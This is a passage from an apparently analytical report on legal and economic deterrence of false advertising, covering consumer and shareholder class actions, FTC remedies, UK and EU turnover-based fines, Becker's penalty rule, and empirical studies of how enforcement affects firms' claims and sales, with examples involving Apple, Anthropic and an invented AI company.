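**Customers who buy for business use** can't sue under some consumer statutes, including the CLRA. Kahn said he bought his plans for personal use, but he also subscribed to use Claude Code for programming, and Tse wanted more detail. Many people who pay $200 a month for a programming tool presumably use it for work. They can still sue for breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation, but separating them from hobbyists could require examining how each subscriber uses the product, which makes it harder to certify a class under the CLRA.

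Few people claim, and the sums are often tiny. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in an earlier case over allegations that Siri had recorded private conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that the parties expected only 3% to 5% of eligible consumers to file claims. The *Stewart et al v. Apple, Inc. Final Approval Order* (2022) concerned 16.9 million accounts sharing a fund of $14.8 million, or 88 cents per account before costs. Only 20 people opted out.

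**Lawyers' fees** come out of the same money that pays customers. In the case over recordings, the lawyers could seek up to $29.6 million for fees and expenses, or 31% of the fund. Tsai quotes Manton Reece, a software developer, who complains that such cases are now "rarely about the customers" and estimates that a typical 25% fee in *Landsheft* would be $62.5 million. Tsai says $25 is little consolation to someone who spent more than $800 on a phone for features that never came, but can't think of a better remedy. A longer return period wouldn't help most buyers much, because they no longer have their old phones.

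Judges can limit these fees. In a separate copyright case brought by authors, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) approved a settlement with Anthropic but granted only part of what the lawyers requested for fees, expenses and payments to the named plaintiffs. A lower fee leaves more for the class, but if judges cut fees too far, lawyers will stop taking cases that are expensive to prove.

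### Shareholder suits

A false claim about an AI product can also mislead investors, who may lose far more than customers do. In June 2025 the shareholder Eric Tucker sued Apple and several of its executives. He alleged that they had misled investors about how soon the new Siri would be ready, and that Apple had no working prototype at the time. The $250 million consumer settlement did not resolve the shareholder suits, according to Top Class Actions.

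Investors can bring a class action without each having to show that they read the false statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, including false information, and that investors relied on that price. This makes it much easier to certify a class. But Congress made these cases harder to start by requiring investors to set out specific facts that strongly suggest the executives knew the truth or were reckless. Investors also generally can't demand internal documents until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss.

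Plaintiffs must also show how much of their loss the false statement caused. Apple's market value fell by about $900 billion between late December 2024 and June 2025, but new tariffs and many other factors affected its share price in those months, so the plaintiffs would have to isolate the part due to Siri.

Anthropic became exposed to such suits when it went public in November 2026. The law is particularly strict about the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. If it contains an important false statement, investors who bought shares in the offering can sue the company under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. They usually don't have to show that they read the document either.

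Damages under Section 11 are measured from the offering price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press (November 2026). Suppose the registration statement had overstated how reliable its models were, and the shares fell to $60 when this was revealed. Investors could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion if all the shares sold in the offering qualified. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If the shares stayed above $83, these investors could claim almost nothing, even if the statement was seriously false.

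A shareholder suit punishes a false claim only if the share price falls. A $1 cut in the value of a subscription might harm millions of customers without affecting the share price. The company or its insurers pay, so current shareholders largely compensate those who bought earlier. Many large funds are in both groups, so they partly compensate themselves.

### Do they deter?

The case for class actions as a deterrent is that private lawyers will bring suits that agencies don't. None of the American enforcement actions over AI claims in the previous section concerned how much use a subscription included, but Kahn sued Anthropic over this about 14 months after it launched the Max plans. A class action can also cost a company money for a first deceptive claim, for which the FTC generally can't fine it. And executives may be more careful about what they approve if a lawsuit could force them to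 hand over internal messages.

Low claim rates weaken the case for class actions as compensation more than as deterrence. The deterrent for Apple is the $250 million it has to pay, and across most of the likely range of claim rates, fewer claims mean larger payments to those who file but don't reduce Apple's total. Low claim rates do weaken deterrence in settlements where the company pays only for the claims it receives.

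A more serious objection is that settlements don't closely reflect guilt. Suppose Larkspur faces a claim for $120 million and would spend $8 million defending itself. If it is innocent but has a 10% chance of losing anyway, its expected damages are $12 million, so with defense costs it gains by settling for anything under $20 million. If it is guilty and has a 50% chance of losing, it would pay up to $68 million to settle. Dishonest companies still pay more, but honest ones pay something too, and the guilty company avoids paying about half of the loss it caused.

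Lawyers also choose cases they can afford to prove, so class actions put the most pressure on claims that customers can already check. Kahn's lawyers needed three emails and a price page, and anyone could see that Siri lacked the features in Apple's advertisements. If a company quietly made a small cut to a model's reasoning effort, a lawyer would have no comparable evidence and would have to risk a large sum on tests before knowing whether there was a case.

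A company under that pressure can deliver more or promise less. Around the time of the *Kahn* ruling, Anthropic replaced Max 20x with Ultra at the same $200 price. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic advertises Ultra as offering ten times Pro's weekly use, with no five-hour limit for verified accounts. It also reports that the $100 plan now offers five times Pro's use per session and per week. Ultra's multiple is half that of Max 20x, but it applies to weekly use, which is the measure in dispute, and it is higher than the six times that Kahn alleges subscribers were getting. Anthropic may have made the change because of the lawsuit, or for commercial reasons.

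## Are penalties large enough relative to profits?

The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim, so a large AI seller could get caught and still profit from the claim. British and European fines can be much larger. Whether these penalties deter a seller depends on how much the false claim earns and how likely the seller is to be penalized.

### Becker's rule

The economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay he first published in 1968, people commit an offense if they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money in some other way. For a company that cares only about its average profit, misconduct doesn't pay when

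chance of a sanction × total penalty > gain from the misconduct

Suppose a false claim earns Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, an extra $100 million. If Larkspur has a 20% chance of being penalized, the penalty must exceed $500 million to make the claim unprofitable on average.

A 20% chance that a company pays is not especially low, because several things have to happen first. With a 50% chance that anyone notices, a 50% chance that an agency or law firm then takes the case, and an 80% chance that it wins or settles, the overall chance is 20%.

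The rule also shows why refunds alone don't deter fraud. If Larkspur only had to return the $100 million when caught, it would lose $20 million on average and keep $80 million.

| Case | Chance of a sanction | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $500 million |
| Easier to prove | 50% | $200 million |
| Harder to prove | 2% | $5 billion |
| Larkspur pays four years later | 20% | $732 million |
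| The case also costs Larkspur $300 million in lost business | 20% | $200 million |
| Harder to prove, with the same lost business | 2% | $4.7 billion |

The fourth row assumes that Larkspur can earn 10% a year on the money while it waits. The last two rows assume that customers learn of the deception only through the case.

The chance of a sanction affects the necessary penalty most because it varies most. It might be 50% for a feature that doesn't exist and 2% for a small cut in reasoning effort, which makes the necessary penalty 25 times as large. Larkspur would have to delay payment for about 34 years to raise the penalty as much. Lost business greatly reduces the fine needed when the chance of a sanction is 20%, but makes little difference at 2%, because customers don't leave over something they never hear about.

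Slow detection also increases the gain. If the claim earns $25 million a year, stopping it after one year instead of four reduces the gain to $25 million and the necessary penalty to $125 million.

In Becker's model, the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity only if offenders like risk, though he noted that judges commonly believe it does so in general. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to severity, and those indifferent to risk respond equally to both. A profitable public company might therefore fear a small chance of a ruinous fine, while a startup running out of money might risk it.

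### What the FTC can collect

The FTC normally can't fine a first offender, but until 2021 it could ask a federal court, under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, to make the company give up the money it had gained. That year, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a payday loan case with $1.27 billion at stake, the Supreme Court ruled that Section 13(b) allows only injunctions.

The FTC may not even be able to get an injunction once a violation has ended. Cooley, a law firm, points out that Section 13(b) applies only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. If Larkspur secretly cut Max's reasoning effort for seven weeks and then restored it, the FTC could be too late to seek an injunction.

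The FTC can still get money for customers under Section 19, but the process is slow. It must first win a case before its own administrative judge and obtain a final order against the company. It must then prove in federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Section 19 allows the court to order refunds and damages but not to punish the company. If customers lost $120 million and Larkspur gained $100 million, full compensation would deter Larkspur only if the chance of having to pay it were above 83%.

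A federal appeals court has now blocked the first of those steps for advertising cases in part of the country. The FTC had accused Intuit of advertising its TurboTax software as free when most taxpayers didn't qualify for the free version. It asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction, lost, and took the case to its own administrative judge. That case led to a 20-year order covering everything Intuit sells.

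The Fifth Circuit threw out that order in March 2026. In *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026), the court held that deceptive advertising claims are so similar to traditional fraud claims that the Constitution reserves them for federal courts. It didn't decide whether Intuit had deceived anyone.

Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) notes that the ruling binds only within the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That limit may matter less than it seems, because the FTC Act lets a company appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. Intuit, which brought this case, is based in California. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions in Texas, so they could probably appeal to the same court.

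In June the Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it wouldn't ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. It called the ruling narrow and said the FTC could still bring such cases in federal court. But because of *AMG*, the FTC can't get money in federal court for an ordinary first deception.

Other courts may disagree with the Fifth Circuit. Five days before that letter, the Supreme Court reversed a different Fifth Circuit ruling that the *Intuit* opinion cites. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission may propose fines without a jury because companies don't have to pay until the government wins a full trial. This reasoning doesn't clearly help the FTC, because its orders bind a company once they are final.

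Four other routes can still lead to a payment:

- **Breaking an earlier order.** The maximum of $53,088 per violation, set out in eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), normally rises each year, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because inflation data for October 2025 were missing, as the Federal Register (2026) records.
- **Breaking a specific rule or statute.** The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists several that carry fines for a first violation, including the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. That law requires companies selling automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the important terms before they take payment details. In 2021 the FTC used it against MoviePass, which it accused of secretly preventing subscribers from seeing as many films as promised.
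- **Ignoring a warning.** The FTC can send companies copies of old decisions against others. It can then seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does the same thing.
- **State cases.** California prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Intuit had already paid $141 million in 2022 to settle with the states over its TurboTax advertising.

When fines are set per violation, the total depends on how a court counts violations. At the maximum fine, Larkspur would need about 9,400 violations of an FTC order to owe $500 million. It would easily pass that number if each misled subscriber counted as a violation. If each day counted instead, it would owe at most $19.4 million for a false claim that stayed online for a year. Judges can also set the fine far below the maximum. In a 1981 case against Reader's Digest, an appeals court counted nearly 18 million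 mailings as separate violations but upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, about 10 cents per mailing.

### Fines based on turnover

In the UK and the EU, the maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. For cases where national authorities act together against a cross-border breach of consumer law, a 2019 EU directive requires member states to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the affected countries.

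If Larkspur has 10 million subscribers paying $30 a month, its turnover is $3.6 billion a year. In the table, a quarter of this is assumed to come from the EU countries involved in the case.

| Law | Maximum fine | Larkspur's maximum | Does it cover misleading advertising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher | $360 million | Yes |
| EU consumer law | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected | $36 million or more | Yes |
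| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $108 million | No, only the provider's duties under the Act |
| FTC Act, first deceptive claim | Generally none | $0 | Yes |

On these assumptions, none of the fines would reach the $500 million needed to deter Larkspur in the starting case. The maximum British fine would deter Larkspur if the chance of paying it were above 28%. A company with Anthropic's reported revenue of $30 billion a year could face fines of up to $3 billion in the UK and $900 million under the AI Act. Actual fines could be lower, and a British regulator might struggle to justify the full amount if most affected customers lived elsewhere.

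A false test score might still breach the AI Act if it appeared in the documentation that providers must give to companies building on their models, but the same score on a page selling subscriptions to the public falls under consumer law.

### Payments compared with revenue and profit

Apple's $250 million settlement over its delayed Siri features equals about 20 hours of the company's profit in its 2025 financial year. Apple made a net profit of $112.0 billion that year on sales of $416.2 billion, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports 4Q 2025 Results* (2025). The iPhone accounted for $209.6 billion of those sales (Apple, 2025).

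The two FTC defendants in the table were private companies, and the public accounts of their cases give revenue but not profit.

| Case | Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $250 million settlement | Annual revenue | 0.06% |
| Apple | $250 million settlement | Annual iPhone sales | 0.12% |
| Apple | $250 million settlement | Annual net profit | 0.22% |
| Air AI | $18 million judgment | Total revenue of about $19 million | 95% |
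| Air AI | $50,000 to pay | The same | 0.3% |
| Growth Cave | $48.6 million in judgments, partly suspended | About $50 million taken from customers | 97% |

The judgments against Air AI and Growth Cave nearly equal the total customers paid, but the FTC often suspends most of a judgment when a defendant can't afford it. The full amount usually becomes due if the defendant lied about its finances.

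Becker's rule compares the penalty with what the company gained by making the false claim instead of an accurate one. Total profit doesn't measure that gain. Most of Apple's $112 billion profit came from products and services that had nothing to do with the new Siri. A company that loses money, as many AI startups do, has no profit to compare a fine with, yet a false claim can still bring it customers.

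Nobody outside Apple knows whether it gained anything from the advertising. The settlement comes to $6.76 for each of the roughly 37 million eligible phones. If the advertising let Apple charge over $6.76 more per phone, it was profitable even after the settlement, leaving aside legal costs and damage to Apple's reputation. The plaintiffs' experts estimated that Apple charged $61.06 more per phone because of the advertising, but Apple denies wrongdoing.

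Apple could also have gained by selling more phones at the same price. Its gross margin was 47.2% in the last quarter of that year. If the same margin applied to an $800 iPhone, Apple would make about $378 on each one, and about 660,000 additional sales, fewer than one for every fifty eligible phones, would cover the settlement. An advertising campaign could plausibly have an effect of that size, but this would be hard to prove because many people would have bought a new iPhone anyway.

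Online sellers can sometimes measure how much a false claim earns them. Suppose Larkspur shows half its visitors a page saying that Max solves 90% of physics problems, and the other half a page with the true figure of 78%. If 5.0% of the first group subscribe and 4.6% of the second, showing the false page to 50 million visitors would add 200,000 subscribers. At $100 of future profit each, the gain is $20 million. If the chance of a sanction is 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh that gain. Few companies would compare a false claim with the true one this directly, but many test different sales pages, and the FTC could demand the results.

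The gain from an undisclosed cut in quality should be easier to estimate, because most of it is money saved on computing. The company's records would show how much less each answer cost after the change.

### The case against maximum penalties

Becker showed that, when offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save on enforcement by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit him with the result that the best fine in that case equals the offender's entire wealth. Becker also mentioned that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh, so a higher penalty can make punishment less likely.

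Very large fines can also discourage true claims. Suppose publishing a truthful test score is worth $20 million to Larkspur, but there is a 1% chance that a court will wrongly find the score misleading. If the fine is $500 million, the expected cost is $5 million, so Larkspur publishes the score. A $5 billion fine raises the expected cost to $50 million, and Larkspur withholds it. Buyers then have less information, and good sellers find it harder to distinguish themselves from bad ones.

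Small firms create the opposite problem, because a fine can't take more than they have. Suppose a startup with $2 million makes another $1 million from a false claim and has a 20% chance of being sanctioned. Under the rule, the penalty should be $5 million, but the startup can lose at most $3 million, including the gain. A fine above that amount adds no deterrence and may bankrupt a firm whose customers still depend on its product. Personal liability for executives may work better, and so may bans like those in the Air AI and Growth Cave cases.

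Rhodes and Wilson (2018) argue in *False advertising* that some false advertising can help buyers. In their model, a monopolist knows whether its product is good or bad and chooses a price and a claim about quality. Buyers can't check the claim, but they know the seller's incentive to lie. If the penalty for lying is high, the seller never lies and buyers believe every claim. If the penalty is low, a seller with a bad product always lies and buyers ignore the claims. If the penalty is in between, a seller with a bad product sometimes lies and buyers partly believe its claims.

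In Rhodes and Wilson's model, weaker penalties lead more buyers to pay too much for a bad product (the persuasion effect). But weaker penalties also make buyers trust advertising less, so the monopolist can't charge as much for a good product (the price effect).

An invented example shows how the price effect can dominate. A monopolist with no running costs faces 50 keen buyers, who would pay $40 for a good product, and 50 casual buyers, who would pay $18. Both groups would pay $10 for a bad one. If claims are always true, the seller of a good product charges $40, because 50 sales at $40 bring in more than 100 sales at $18. Only the keen buyers purchase it, and they gain nothing because the price equals what the product is worth to them. The seller of a bad product charges $10, and buyers gain nothing for the same reason.

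Now suppose that claims are worthless and half of all products are good. Keen buyers will pay $25 and casual ones $14, the average of what good and bad products are worth to them. The seller earns most by charging everyone $14. Keen buyers then gain $11 on average, although those who get a bad product lose $4. Casual buyers break even on average.

With other patterns of demand, the persuasion effect is larger and buyers do better with strict penalties. Rhodes and Wilson work out which patterns favor which policy. Their main model also rests on assumptions that AI services only partly meet:

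| Assumption | Does it hold for AI services? |
|---|---|
| Buyers can't check the claim before they pay | Largely, for capability and for which model answers |
| There is one seller | No, although switching can be costly for businesses |
| Good and bad products cost the same to supply | No, since larger models and longer reasoning cost more |
| The seller adjusts its price to what buyers believe | Weakly, because many subscriptions keep the same round prices when models change |
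| Buyers know how often sellers lie and discount claims accordingly | Doubtful for a new product whose quality they can't judge |
| Quality is fixed before the sale | No, the seller can change it at any time |

The price effect requires a seller with the power to overcharge and buyers suspicious enough to push the price down. If several companies charge $20 a month regardless of what people think of their latest test scores, more lying would probably just disappoint more customers. A seller that saves money by supplying the worse product has an extra reason to lie, which the main model leaves out.

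*Regulating Product Communication* models price competition and finds that fines on false claims can reduce profits for both high-quality and low-quality firms. This isn't necessarily bad for buyers.

A better reason to keep penalties moderate in the AI business is that large ones could deter honest sellers from making claims. This risk is greatest for claims that experts could reasonably dispute, such as a benchmark score that changes with the test conditions. It is much smaller for a claim about which model answered a request, because the seller can check its own logs before making the claim.

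## Does enforcement change what firms claim?

Enforcement can stop a company from repeating a false claim, discourage other companies from making similar ones, and inform buyers that the claim was false. Suppose the FTC acts against Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, for advertising that Max solves 90% of university physics problems. Larkspur may remove the figure from its website. A rival that was about to publish an inflated score may decide against it. Subscribers who chose Max because of the figure may learn that the real figure is 78%. Any of these can happen without the others, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the rest.

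### Stopping the claim

Getting a company to drop a claim is relatively easy and often takes no penalty. The National Advertising Division, the industry watchdog that criticized Apple's "Available Now" banner, can't fine anyone, and companies take part voluntarily. Even so, *Regulation of Advertising* (Mathios and Plummer, 1988), a study by FTC staff economists, looked at cases reported between 1975 and 1981 and found that advertisers changed or dropped over 95% of the active campaigns that the watchdog judged to lack evidence. Some of those changes were probably small, since a company can often satisfy the watchdog by rewording an advertisement.

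Companies also drop claims for their own reasons. Apple withdrew its Siri advertisements when it postponed the advertised features, before a watchdog had ruled, whereas Tesla renamed its driving systems while a California regulator was threatening its licenses. Counting every abandoned claim as a result of enforcement therefore overstates what enforcement achieves.

Enforcement often comes too late to stop the original claim. Mathios and Plummer give the example of cases against three painkiller makers, including Sterling Drug, that lasted from 1973 to 1985. An FTC order can still restrict later advertising, and it may cover more than the original claim. After investigating Sears over dishwasher advertisements, for example, the FTC issued an order that applied to a broad category of major appliances.

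A company under such an order may also advertise less. The economist Sam Peltzman studied this in a 1981 paper. *No Toothless Tigers at the FTC* (1982), a review in the journal *Regulation*, summarizes an earlier draft. In 18 cases the FTC decided after 1969, companies generally increased their advertising before the complaint and reduced it afterward, most sharply two to four years after the FTC's order. Peltzman concluded that a complaint tends to reduce all advertising for the brand, which would include true advertisements.

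### What investors expect a case to cost

Until 1975 the FTC couldn't fine a company for a first false advertisement or obtain refunds for its customers, and critics called the agency toothless. Peltzman tested that criticism by looking at how share prices changed when the FTC filed a complaint. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a sudden fall is an estimate of what the case will cost the company, including any lost sales. He found that share prices fell by an average of 3.1% from a month before the complaint to a month after it.

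Mathios and Plummer extended this work to 136 FTC cases from between 1962 and 1985. For each company, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market, and then calculated

abnormal return = actual return − (the share's usual return + b × market return)

The coefficient b measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose a share usually rises by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%, and its expected return is zero when the market is flat. If it falls by 0.5% on the day of an FTC complaint while the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −1.7%. Other news can affect a company on the same day, but these effects should roughly cancel out over many cases.

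| Event | Observations | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC files a complaint and the company contests it | 39 | −1.2% |
| The FTC's administrative judge rules against the company | 19 | −1.8% |
| The commissioners then issue a final order | 19 | −1.9% |
| The FTC announces a complaint and a settlement together | 62 | No detectable change |
| The FTC dismisses the case | 4 | No detectable change |
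| The industry watchdog rules against the company, which doesn't appeal | 13 | No detectable change |

In the study, a company that fought its case and lost at each stage would lose about 4.9% of its value in total. Only one of the 19 final orders required the company to compensate customers, so investors must have expected most of the cost to come from legal fees, restrictions on advertising and damage to the company's reputation.

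A loss of this size could be a serious deterrent. If Larkspur were worth $10 billion, 4.9% would be $490 million, close to the $500 million penalty that would deter it in the starting case of the previous section. But the percentage may not apply to a much larger company. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, the same percentage would be $86 billion, nearly three times its reported annual revenue in April 2026. Mathios and Plummer assume that a case costs every company the same share of its value, but they acknowledge that legal and compliance costs may be closer to a fixed sum, which would hardly matter to a very large company.

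The study shows that enforcement can be expensive enough to discourage other companies, but not that it did. Companies that did nothing wrong can also bear the cost. Shares in the four companies whose cases the FTC later dismissed lost an average of 2.1% when it filed its complaints, and they didn't recover when it dropped the cases. Four companies are too few to measure this effect precisely, but if a complaint alone is expensive, the risk of one may deter companies from making true claims as well as false ones.

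### Why settlements seem to cost nothing

The 62 settlements are most relevant to AI companies because most of the AI cases described earlier also ended in settlements. If a company can settle on the day the FTC announces its case and lose nothing, the threat of a case is much weaker.

Mathios and Plummer suggest that investors may have heard about these investigations earlier, so the share price had already fallen by the time the FTC announced the settlement. Some evidence supports this. Before the early 1970s, the FTC sometimes announced an investigation months before a settlement. In 11 such cases, shares fell by an average of 2.5% over the five days around the investigation announcement and didn't change detectably at the settlement announcement.

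Higgins and McChesney (2003), in *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, offer another explanation, that some of the claims the FTC attacks never increased sales. They studied a case against Interstate Bakeries, which makes Wonder Bread. In its television advertisements, a comic professor looked into a child's ear and saw sleepy brain cells, which began dancing and wanted to do homework after the child ate a slice. The FTC took this as a claim that the calcium in the bread quickly improves children's thinking, and said the company lacked adequate evidence for it. Interstate denied making this claim.

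The FTC announced the case and the settlement together in March 2002. Interstate's share price did not react significantly, and neither did that of a competing bakery, which should have gained if Wonder Bread had suffered.

Higgins and McChesney analyzed three years of weekly Wonder Bread sales in 21 cities, allowing for prices, coupons and competitors' advertising. The advertisements with the dancing brain cells sold no more bread than the company's other advertisements. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, although the data couldn't rule out a gain of less than 1%. Interstate had also stopped showing the advertisements more than a year before the settlement because it thought they weren't working, so the order took nothing valuable from the company.

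Higgins and McChesney had consulted for Interstate on the case, though they say nobody asked or paid them to write the paper. The FTC's lawyers disagreed with them, arguing that a company wouldn't make a claim it didn't expect to influence buyers. The FTC's economists added that failing to find an effect on sales doesn't prove there was none.

Higgins and McChesney also argue that the case was not worth bringing, because buyers could have lost at most about $91,000, while a wrongful case could cost Interstate $16.3 million. They get the second figure by assuming that Interstate's shares would fall by 1.3%, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the shares didn't fall.

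Even if the explanation is right, a company with a very profitable false claim could still lose a lot by giving it up in a settlement. Cases that are cheap to settle may be more likely to settle early, because a company whose false claim earns nothing has little reason to fight for it.

### What a false claim earns

Sales data show this more directly than share prices do. Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, followed four products after the FTC ended false or unsupported health claims about them:

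- Kellogg's Frosted Mini-Wheats, a breakfast cereal that supposedly improved children's attentiveness by nearly 20%
- Dannon's Activia, a yogurt that supposedly helped with slow digestion
- Dannon's DanActive, a yogurt drink that supposedly helped people avoid colds and flu
- Airborne, a supplement that supposedly protected people from colds

Buyers would have found these claims hard to check even after using the product, which makes them more like claims about an AI model's reasoning than claims about a missing feature.

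Rao and Wang used purchase records from about 40,000 to 60,000 American households between 2004 and 2012. They compared sales before and after each FTC order, since neither the companies nor their customers chose when the FTC would announce it. They controlled for prices and advertising, and checked whether sales also fell for similar products that few people would buy as a substitute. For the cereal, they used Quaker Oats, which people eat hot. They also repeated the test at an earlier date when each product's market share had fallen without an FTC order.

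All four products lost sales after the orders. The table compares the fall in monthly revenue four months later with each product's average monthly revenue, calculated from Rao and Wang's annual estimates.

| Product | Average monthly revenue | Fall in monthly revenue | Fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted Mini-Wheats | $12.4 million | $3.5 million | 28% |
| Activia | $31.3 million | $3.8 million | 12% |
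| DanActive | $2.6 million | $0.4 million | 16% |
| Airborne | $5.4 million | $3.6 million | 67% |

The result for Activia is less certain than the others. Yoplait, a competing yogurt that the order didn't cover, lost even more of its market share. Rao and Wang suggest that doubts about Activia may have spread to Yoplait because both appealed to similar customers. But another competitor, Chobani, was growing quickly at the time, and both brands may have been losing customers to it.

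The makers of all four products had settled with the FTC, so a settlement can reduce sales. Mathios and Plummer found no loss in share value from such cases, but both results could be true, because a loss of $3.5 million a month on one cereal would be hard to see in the share price of a company the size of Kellogg.

Households that first bought Frosted Mini-Wheats after the claim appeared in January 2008 cut back more sharply after the order than households that had bought it before. The cereal also lost more of its market share where Kellogg had advertised more. The other three products had carried their claims since they went on sale, so Rao and Wang couldn't make the same comparison of households. They found that these products attracted fewer new customers around the time of the orders but mostly kept their existing ones.

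Peltzman had predicted this pattern. He reasoned that existing customers already know the product, so a false claim mainly attracts people who haven't tried it. His sales data only weakly supported this, and the effects he found on customer loyalty were often temporary. An AI seller's subscribers already know whether they like the product, so they may stay after learning that a test score was false. They are less protected against a hidden change of model, because they can't tell from using the product which model answers.

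Rao and Wang also estimated that the claim brought Kellogg $105 million in extra revenue, assuming it caused the whole increase in the cereal's market share between January 2008 and September 2010, when the share returned to about its earlier level. The estimate could be too high, because other things may have contributed to the increase. Kellogg later agreed to a $4 million fund to settle a class action. Leaving aside legal costs, the claim would have been profitable if Kellogg had kept more than 3.8% of the estimated extra revenue as profit.

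More than half of those 32 months came after the FTC's order. If Rao and Wang are right about the cause, Kellogg benefited from the claim long after dropping it, because some of the customers it had attracted kept buying the cereal.

### Telling buyers

An order that only stops a claim may leave the company with the customers the claim brought in. In the previous section, Larkspur gained 200,000 subscribers from a false test score. At $5 of monthly profit each, they bring in $1 million a month. Removing the score stops new people from subscribing because of it but doesn't affect those who already have. If 3% of them leave each month for ordinary reasons, about 119,000 will still be paying 17 months later. Telling them the score was false would give them a reason to leave sooner.

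A federal appeals court confirmed in 1977 that the FTC could make companies correct their past advertising, but the agency has used that power only a few times since, as Gupta (2023) points out in *Correcting Corrective Advertising*. One of those times was a case against companies that sold "unlimited minutes" for calls to prisoners and provided no minutes. Under a settlement that a court approved in 2021, the companies had to notify past and future customers of the false claims, on their websites and by email, for two years.

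The FTC has gone further than usual in its AI cases, requiring both DoNotPay and Workado to notify customers directly. Direct notice is easier for software than for cereal, because a software seller knows who its subscribers are and can email them all at almost no cost.

Rao and Wang measured the effect of informing buyers together with the effect of removing the claim, so nobody can tell from their data how much each contributed to the fall in sales. News agencies and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the order against Kellogg on the day the FTC announced it, and some people may have stopped buying the cereal because they learned that the claim was false. Kellogg also had to remove the claim from its packaging, so others may never have started buying the cereal because they didn't see the claim.

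### Lost reputation

The largest estimates of what a company loses by deceiving people come from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that the SEC acted against between 1978 and 2002 for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. Lost reputation cost the companies over 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties combined.

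Karpoff and colleagues define lost reputation as the future income a company loses because customers buy less and because lenders, investors and business partners demand better terms. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the additional loss and lost reputation for $2.71, which don't add up to exactly $3.08 because of rounding.

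A company that inflated its value by $100 million would lose, on average, $408 million when someone exposed the fraud. Of that loss, $100 million only corrects the overstatement, about $36 million reflects legal penalties, and about $271 million reflects lost business and more expensive financing.

These results are averages for companies that the SEC caught and acted against, so they measure how much exposure costs a company but not how likely exposure is. The effect of lost reputation is also hard to separate from that of other bad news. When a company admits that its accounts were false, investors may also learn that its managers are incompetent or that its business is weaker than they thought, and the share price will reflect all of this.

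There are good reasons to expect a company to lose less when it deceives its customers than when it deceives its investors. Accounting fraud deceives the investors and lenders who set the company's share price and decide whether to finance it, and they react as soon as they learn of the fraud. Many of Larkspur's subscribers might never hear that it had overstated a test score. Those who did might have lost only a few dollars, and they might not trust Larkspur's competitors any more than Larkspur. Mathios and Plummer's results are consistent with this, since companies defeated at every stage of an advertising case lost about 5% of their value, and those that settled at once had no detectable loss.

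But Karpoff and colleagues also found that reputation losses were larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, the unwritten promises people expect a company to keep. AI subscriptions depend heavily on such promises. Larkspur's customers expect next month's service to be about as good as this month's, although its terms don't guarantee this. Secretly changing the model could therefore damage Larkspur's reputation more than an exaggerated health claim would damage a cereal maker's. Business customers would be especially likely to react, because they build their own products on the model and have more to lose.

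The estimate applies more directly when an AI company deceives its investors, because the people it deceives also finance it. The SEC found that Presto deceived investors, and prosecutors allege that Nate did.

### When customers can check

In Becker's formula, raising the chance of detection deters as effectively as raising the penalty. Ski resorts provide an unusual test of this, because they report their own snowfall every day and outsiders can check the reports against weather data.

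Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, collected snowfall reports from 437 resorts in the United States and Canada over the four winters from 2004–2005 to 2007–2008. The resorts reported more snow than government sources did, but this could be because resorts are built in snowy places, so the researchers compared weekends with weekdays. Snowfall isn't noticeably higher on weekends, but resorts have more to gain from reporting snow then, when many people are deciding where to ski.

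Ski resorts reported about 22% more fresh snow on weekends than on weekdays, a difference of 0.24 inches. Government estimates showed a much smaller difference that could easily have been chance. Adjusting for those estimates reduced the unexplained excess to about 0.18 inches. Most resorts seemed to report accurately, but perhaps 10% to 15% exaggerated by at least half an inch on weekends. Resorts were also more likely to round a trace of snow up to an inch on weekends than on weekdays.

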